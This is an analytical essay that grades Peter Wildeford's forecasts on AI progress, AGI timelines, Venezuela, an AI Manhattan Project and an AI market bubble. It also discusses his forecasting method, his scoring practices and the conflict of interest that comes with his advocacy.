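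Wildeford's broader claim did well, as progress continued after GPT-5. By early 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, after correcting an earlier figure of 14.5. On its expanded set of tasks, METR calculates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, faster than the seven-month doubling it first reported.

### AGI in 2027 and the automation of science

On October 15, 2025, Wildeford wrote that "the hype crowd was wrong" and "We're not getting AGI in 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. In the same post, he rejected the view that progress had halted, arguing that test results had stayed on trend all year. His claim that progress had not halted has held up, for the reasons above.

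The forecast about AGI remains open until the end of 2027. It will be hard to grade even then, because Wildeford didn't define AGI in the post or give a probability. The flat wording suggests near-certainty, but that could mean a 5% chance of AGI or a 0.1% chance, and the two would get very different log scores if AGI arrived in 2027.

On November 2, 2025, Wildeford responded to statements by Anthropic and OpenAI about automating science within three years. Wildeford called those timelines "too aggressive" and gave a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 20 years, or November 2029 to November 2045. If the remaining 10% is split evenly between the two ends, this implies about a 5% chance of automation before November 2029 and an even lower chance of the companies meeting their three-year target.

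Neither forecast has resolved, but METR's 2026 figures make the one about science seem less likely to come true. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, they would reach about 12,000 hours by November 2029, or six years of full-time work. Even if they doubled every seven months, as they did earlier, they would reach about 900 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work. An AI that could succeed at half of the projects of that length might do much of scientists' computer work.

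These horizons come mostly from software and research tasks, though, and METR's note on limitations gives a reason not to generalize too quickly. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, and Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

The AGI forecast could therefore still turn out right under a demanding definition of AGI. A 5% chance of automated science before late 2029 now looks too low, at least if "science" includes fields that need no laboratory. If the outcome does fall outside the 90% interval, that would be a single miss, and a well-calibrated forecaster should expect to miss one in ten such intervals.

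### Venezuela

US forces struck Caracas on January 3, 2026, captured President Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York to face charges, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2026) reports that the odds of a capture by the end of January had been as low as 5.5% on the prediction market Polymarket, and that its competitor Kalshi had put the chance of Maduro leaving office before February at 7%.

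It's unclear whether Wildeford published a probability before the raid. His general rule that "nothing ever happens" would have implied a low one, but the rule can't be scored because it isn't a dated forecast. A forecaster who agreed with Polymarket's 5.5% would have received a Brier score of 0.89. That is a poor score, but it wouldn't prove bad judgment, since about one in 18 events with such odds should happen. The US government had also kept the raid secret, even from top members of Congress. One Polymarket account, less than a week old, bet only on Maduro's exit and a US war with Venezuela, and its winnings raised suspicions of insider trading.

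After the raid, Wildeford published a post in The Power Law titled "Maduro has been captured. What's next?", and he does not appear to have published grades for its forecasts since. A grader could start with who governed afterwards. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez took office as acting president on January 5, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Delcy Rodríguez be President of Venezuela on 30 April 2026?* (2026) drew 286 forecasts from 90 people. Rodríguez was still president on April 30. Because the question names a person, an office and a day, a "Yes" leaves little room for dispute, whereas a prediction that Venezuela would stay unstable would be much easier to grade generously.

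### Protection against lenient grading

The spreadsheet is a more reliable record than the posts. It gives a probability for every prediction and keeps old failures next to the successes, so a miss would disappear only if someone deliberately deleted it. Readers can also check how predictions were resolved, as the C-SPAN row shows. But Wildeford could still add predictions that felt easy and leave out those that didn't, and readers have no list of the skipped questions.

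Social media posts are dated and public, which makes them harder to rewrite later. But a feed doesn't record whether predictions came true, and people are more tempted to repost their successes than their failures. Readers also have to search later posts to find out whether Wildeford still holds an old view. Some of the claims are too vague to grade. In October 2025 Wildeford published a post titled "AI is probably not a bubble". The title gives no numerical probability, and the claim could remain arguable for years.

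Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, is a useful comparison. In December 2024, Cotra registered predictions for 2025 in a survey by the forecasting group Sage, which wrote the 11 questions and later judged the outcomes. Cotra then reported the results, including the misses, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated AI companies' annualized revenue, predicting about $17 billion when Sage's figure was $30.5 billion. Cotra suspected that Sage had used too low a starting figure for 2024, which would make the revenue miss smaller.

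In the predictions for 2026, Cotra also put numbers on ideas that Wildeford left undefined. Cotra gave a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year, defined as a leading company being able to fire all its technical staff and have progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. Cotra admits the threshold is arbitrary, and no company is likely to run the test. But readers know roughly what would count, and Cotra could notice when the evidence changed. Within two months of making the predictions, Cotra wrote that the ones about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

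## Forecasting method and its use in writing on AI policy

In 2022, Wildeford told Clearer Thinking that a prediction needs a specific percentage and specific criteria, including a date. By that standard, a post that gives no probability for AGI by 2027 doesn't contain a real prediction. He suggested that instead of saying driverless cars will probably arrive soon, a forecaster could say that 20% of taxi rides will be in driverless cars by the end of 2025. This example has specific criteria and a date, but it gives no probability, because the 20% is a share of rides.

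### From a base rate to a forecast

In the interview, Wildeford described habits rather than a fixed procedure. Once a question is precise, a forecaster looks for a base rate, and the main danger is choosing the wrong one. Wildeford's brother predicted with extreme confidence that the January 6 rioters would not get into the Senate building, because nobody had done so since the War of 1812. Wildeford thought this history was a good reason for such a strong claim. However, it supported the claim only for an ordinary day, and very few days since 1812 had involved a large, angry crowd marching on the Capitol.

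Wildeford also leans towards predicting no change. Polymarket headlined its interview with Wildeford "Nothing Ever Happens", and Wildeford republished it the next day under the same headline. The phrase is an internet joke about dramatic predictions that do not come true. As a forecasting rule, it means assuming that little will change by the deadline and moving far from that assumption only on strong evidence.

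Greenberg explained on the podcast how new evidence then shifts the estimate. If the odds are three to one in favor of an event, and new evidence is five times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it isn't, the odds become fifteen to one, which raises the probability from 75% to 94%. Wildeford said he usually converts probabilities to odds for such calculations, then converts back because he finds it hard to think in odds.

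Wildeford also checks other people's forecasts, and thinks most news readers would learn more from Metaculus than from the news. He considers prediction markets useful only one or two years ahead, since few people will lock up their money for longer. He also recalled a Metaculus question about Elon Musk that attracted thousands of inexperienced forecasters, who skewed the result.

Wildeford's final habit is scoring his own predictions. He had logged 255 for 2021 by late that year. Of these, 149 had resolved, and he reported an average Brier score of 0.159. His 80% confidence intervals were too narrow, containing the right answer only about 70% of the time. If his errors followed a bell curve, the intervals needed to be about a quarter wider.

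Wildeford called his first-year forecasts "very atrocious" and suggested that beginners leave a practice year off their record. That is reasonable if they announce the practice year in advance, since someone who decides afterwards can discard a bad year.

### A worked example: the Omicron variant

Wildeford's main example in the interview was the Omicron variant of COVID, which had appeared a few weeks before the recording. He pointed out that nobody can score a forecast that Omicron will be a "big deal", and suggested asking instead whether the US would have more than 200,000 cases a week. This threshold shows why the base rate matters, because the US already had around 700,000 cases a week and so the answer was already Yes.

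A better question for early December 2021 would have been whether the US would average more than 200,000 cases a *day* at any point before the end of January. Wildeford gave no forecast for this, so the estimates here are only illustrative:

| Step | Reasoning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | One of the four earlier US waves passed 200,000 a day | 25% |
| No change | Cases were near 100,000 a day and would have to double | 15% |
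| New evidence | Omicron cases were doubling every few days in South Africa, which is perhaps five times as likely if a US surge is coming | 47% |
| Other forecasters | Average with a crowd forecast of, say, 65% | 56% |

A forecaster would then raise the estimate as US cases climbed. The average passed 200,000 a day before the end of December. The 56% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.72 for someone who stopped at the no-change step.

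### When "nothing ever happens" works

The no-change rule works best with short deadlines. Suppose a type of event happens at random about once a decade. The chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is 0.8% for a month, 9.5% for a year and 63% for a decade. Forecasting that nothing will happen is therefore excellent for the next month but bad for the next ten years.

People also tend to overestimate probabilities on news questions, because such questions are written when something dramatic seems possible. Wildeford's example was a report, based on unsourced rumors, that the White House would nominate Kamala Harris to the Supreme Court. He thought the chance was remote, and no nomination followed. Experienced bettors see the same bias in markets. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* lists an interview with Domer, the top trader by volume on Polymarket, about why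 prediction markets overestimate the chance of a crisis over Taiwan.

Forecasters can take the rule too far. In his early spreadsheet, Wildeford underestimated the chances of several unlikely events involving Trump, who kept doing things presidents don't normally do.

The rule is also ambiguous when something is already changing quickly. If AI time horizons double every 131 days, "no change" could mean that the horizon stays where it is or that it keeps doubling. After one year, the two forecasts differ by a factor of seven. Wildeford forecasts AI progress by extrapolating the trend.

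Recent results support that choice. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more mixed picture. The median forecast was badly off only on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where it was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the trend, and many had wrongly expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores.

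Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI mostly earned them by taking trend lines seriously, and that this method often fails or misleads on politics, economics and culture. Nardo's example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 AI forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions largely held up, while most of its political and cultural ones didn't. Wildeford's contest record is strongest as evidence of skill on the kind of question Nardo considers harder, at least over a single year. AI policy requires both technical and political forecasting, since a forecaster has to predict how a slow-moving government will react to technology that changes quickly.

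### The Manhattan Project forecast

The post "Should the US do a Manhattan Project for AGI?" is a good example of how Wildeford uses forecasts in policy arguments. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, according to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). Wildeford cites a 34% chance of a government-led project and argues that such a project is neither inevitable nor wise.

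The 34% estimate comes from Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, not from Wildeford. The paper describes a three-hour workshop that IAPS held with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first "AIR-10" system, assuming that someone in the US develops it by the end of 2035. AIR-10 means AI that makes leading teams' research on algorithms and model designs ten times faster. A project counted as government-led only if the government controlled when development started and stopped and also acquired the finished model.

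Wildeford ran the training at the start, in which experts practiced giving 90% confidence intervals for quantities such as Metaculus's forecast on whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2026. Participants then made forecasts alone before seeing one another's numbers and reasons under pseudonyms. The organizers showed them data on 35 past American innovations, a facilitator from RAND led a discussion, and everyone made a final forecast.

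The historical data gave very different base rates depending on which past projects seemed most like AIR-10:

| Type of past project | Led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Historically significant AI models | 23% |

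A statistical tool that treated all five types as equally relevant gave 59%. Participants' estimates were much lower, averaging 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the policy experts. Their 90% intervals ran from 11% to 61% on average. Four participants thought the government would rather support private companies than take over, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before the government could organize a project. The discussion did little to change anyone's mind.

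The 34% estimate supports Wildeford's claim that a government-led project isn't inevitable, as would any similar number. But it is easy to misread because it assumes that an American developer reaches AIR-10 by 2035. If the chance of that were 50%, the overall chance of a government-led project building AIR-10 by then would be 17%.

A huge government program that lost the race to a private company would also count as a No under this definition, as would a government takeover of a finished model. But the 34% includes arrangements that few people would call a Manhattan Project, such as a contract with a single company (9%). The closest match to a Manhattan Project, a government-led consortium of several labs, got 14%. In mid-2026 Metaculus had a median date of February 2028 for the launch of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project toward AGI. This date doesn't contradict the workshop's forecast,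 because launching a project is easier than finishing first.

Judging whether a project would be wise requires comparing what would happen with and without one, and the 34% has no bearing on that comparison. Berg and Ho estimate that a project could speed up the growth of AI computing power by two years, which is a benefit for someone who mainly fears China and a drawback for someone who mainly fears losing control of AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively argues against centralization because it would concentrate power, but calls the overall question very unclear.

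Anderson-Samways and Delaney warn that overconfident claims that a project is coming could lead other countries to start their own. The forecast therefore still matters to the policy debate, because arguing that a project isn't inevitable could make an arms race slightly less likely.

### Forecasts and advice in other posts

In *AI is probably not a bubble*, Wildeford gives roughly a 30% chance of an AI-driven market correction within three years in which "AI-heavy stocks" fall more than 20%. He gives about 55% to a milder path in which OpenAI renegotiates some deals and perhaps accepts a lower valuation, but AI keeps improving and the market doesn't crash. He does not describe the remaining 15%.

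Wildeford's 30% makes sense only for falls that are "AI-driven". The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell more than 20% from a peak in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025. At that rate, the chance of another such fall within three years would be nearly 80%. Wildeford doesn't explain how to tell whether AI caused a fall, so if AI stocks fall 25% during a trade war by October 2028, people could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast came true.

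The post contains little policy advice. Wildeford mainly asks readers not to dismiss AI as another cryptocurrency craze. He also declines to forecast a recession, saying that doing so is beyond his ability. That fits his view in the 2022 interview that people should admit when they can't make an informed prediction.

His argument depends on AI improving fast enough to pay for the investment, and he uses METR's time horizons as evidence that it might eventually automate the whole economy. One reader accused him of a double standard, pointing out that the tasks are narrow and that a 50% success rate is far too low for automation. This is a fair criticism of using the chart alone, but it may only mean that automation would take longer. If the horizon at an acceptable success rate were fifty times shorter and doubled just as quickly, it would reach any given length about two years after the 50%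 horizon did.

Another reader objects that customers can easily switch between AI models, so competition could keep profits low even if the technology transforms the economy. This objection is harder to answer, and Wildeford himself describes how investors in British railways lost fortunes in the 1840s even though railways proved enormously valuable. Good forecasts of AI progress are therefore not enough to predict AI stock prices.

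An August 2025 post on export controls mixes forecast and advice more closely. Wildeford wrote in the subtitle that loosening the controls "would surrender America's technological advantage". This predicts the effect of a policy but gives no probability, date or measure of the advantage. A version that readers could check would estimate how likely a Chinese company is to have the best AI model by a given date if the controls are loosened, and how likely if they are kept. Only one of these estimates could be scored, depending on which policy the government chose.

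Wildeford's September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. According to the review's subtitle, anyone who isn't "at least a little doomy" isn't paying attention. "A little doomy" could mean a 2% or a 20% chance of doom. Either might justify expensive precautions, but the case for a halt also depends on its downsides and on whether countries would comply. No one could ever score the book's central forecast as correct, because no one would survive if it came true.

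### Long-range questions

The contests tested Wildeford on questions that resolved within a year, but AI policy often depends on events that are further away and have no close precedent. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* discounted superforecasters' 2022 estimates of when AGI would arrive, arguing that these forecasters had made very inaccurate forecasts of computing power, didn't seem to know much about AI, and had earned their status by forecasting near-term politics.

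There is little direct evidence on long-range forecasting skill. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite two studies in which structured group forecasts did well over decades, and one on the long-range accuracy of superforecasters. That last study covered only things that change slowly, and they don't think their own question fits that description. Conditional questions, like the one in their workshop, add another difficulty. Alexander (2026) lists them among the open problems for AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

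Todd's results suggest that the usual habits of superforecasters can make forecasts about AI worse. Wildeford avoids part of the problem by extrapolating, but may still be too cautious. Todd found that people would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to the three-year target for automating science, science would be automated in three to nine years. Most of that range falls in the early part of Wildeford's interval of four to 20 years.

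In the 2022 interview, Wildeford's approach to difficult forecasting questions was to stay closer to 50% or make no forecast. Staying near 50% works for some yes-or-no questions, but not for dates. Suppose a forecaster with no idea when AGI will arrive gives equal chances, 33% each, to 2026–2030, 2031–2040 and "later". If the same person divides 2026–2040 into single years, "later" drops to 6%. Greenberg pointed out that dates have no obvious default, and Wildeford agreed that how much probability to put on the open-ended last period was "kind of an unsolved problem".

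Giving numbers is still worthwhile. Greenberg described survey results in which people took "improbable" to mean anything from 1% to 50%, so a writer who avoids numbers may hide a large disagreement. Anderson-Samways and Delaney note that Metaculus gave only a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". The definitions differ, but readers can see the gap between 13% and 34% and ask what explains it. Even a vague estimate can guide policy. It would be odd to prepare for both outcomes if the chance were 1% or 99%, but the workshop's range was so wide that Anderson-Samways and Delaney recommend measures that would help whether or not the government takes over, such as protecting AI models from theft.

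### The advocate's conflict of interest

Wildeford's job at an AI safety lobbying group gives him a stake in how people see AI. Forecasts of rapid progress and arguments that AI isn't a bubble both make regulation seem more urgent. An advocate can give an honest probability for every question and still introduce bias by choosing questions that help the cause.

Some of his forecasts go against that interest. For instance, his 2025 predictions of slower progress than AI companies expected make the problem seem less urgent. In the Manhattan Project post, he used a figure of 34%, although Metaculus's 13% would have made a project look even less inevitable. But the 34% came from an institute he co-founded and a workshop he helped run, so it isn't independent support for his view.

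Greenberg raised a version of this objection in the 2022 interview, asking how convenient it was for a good forecaster to tell people to trust good forecasters. Wildeford conceded that podcast guests appear partly to promote themselves, and told listeners to find people with track records and check them. That is a good reply to doubts about his skill, but he gave it before his lobbying job, and it doesn't settle whether to follow his policy advice. Two people who accept the 34% estimate can still disagree about a Manhattan Project if one worries more about China and the other about concentrated power.
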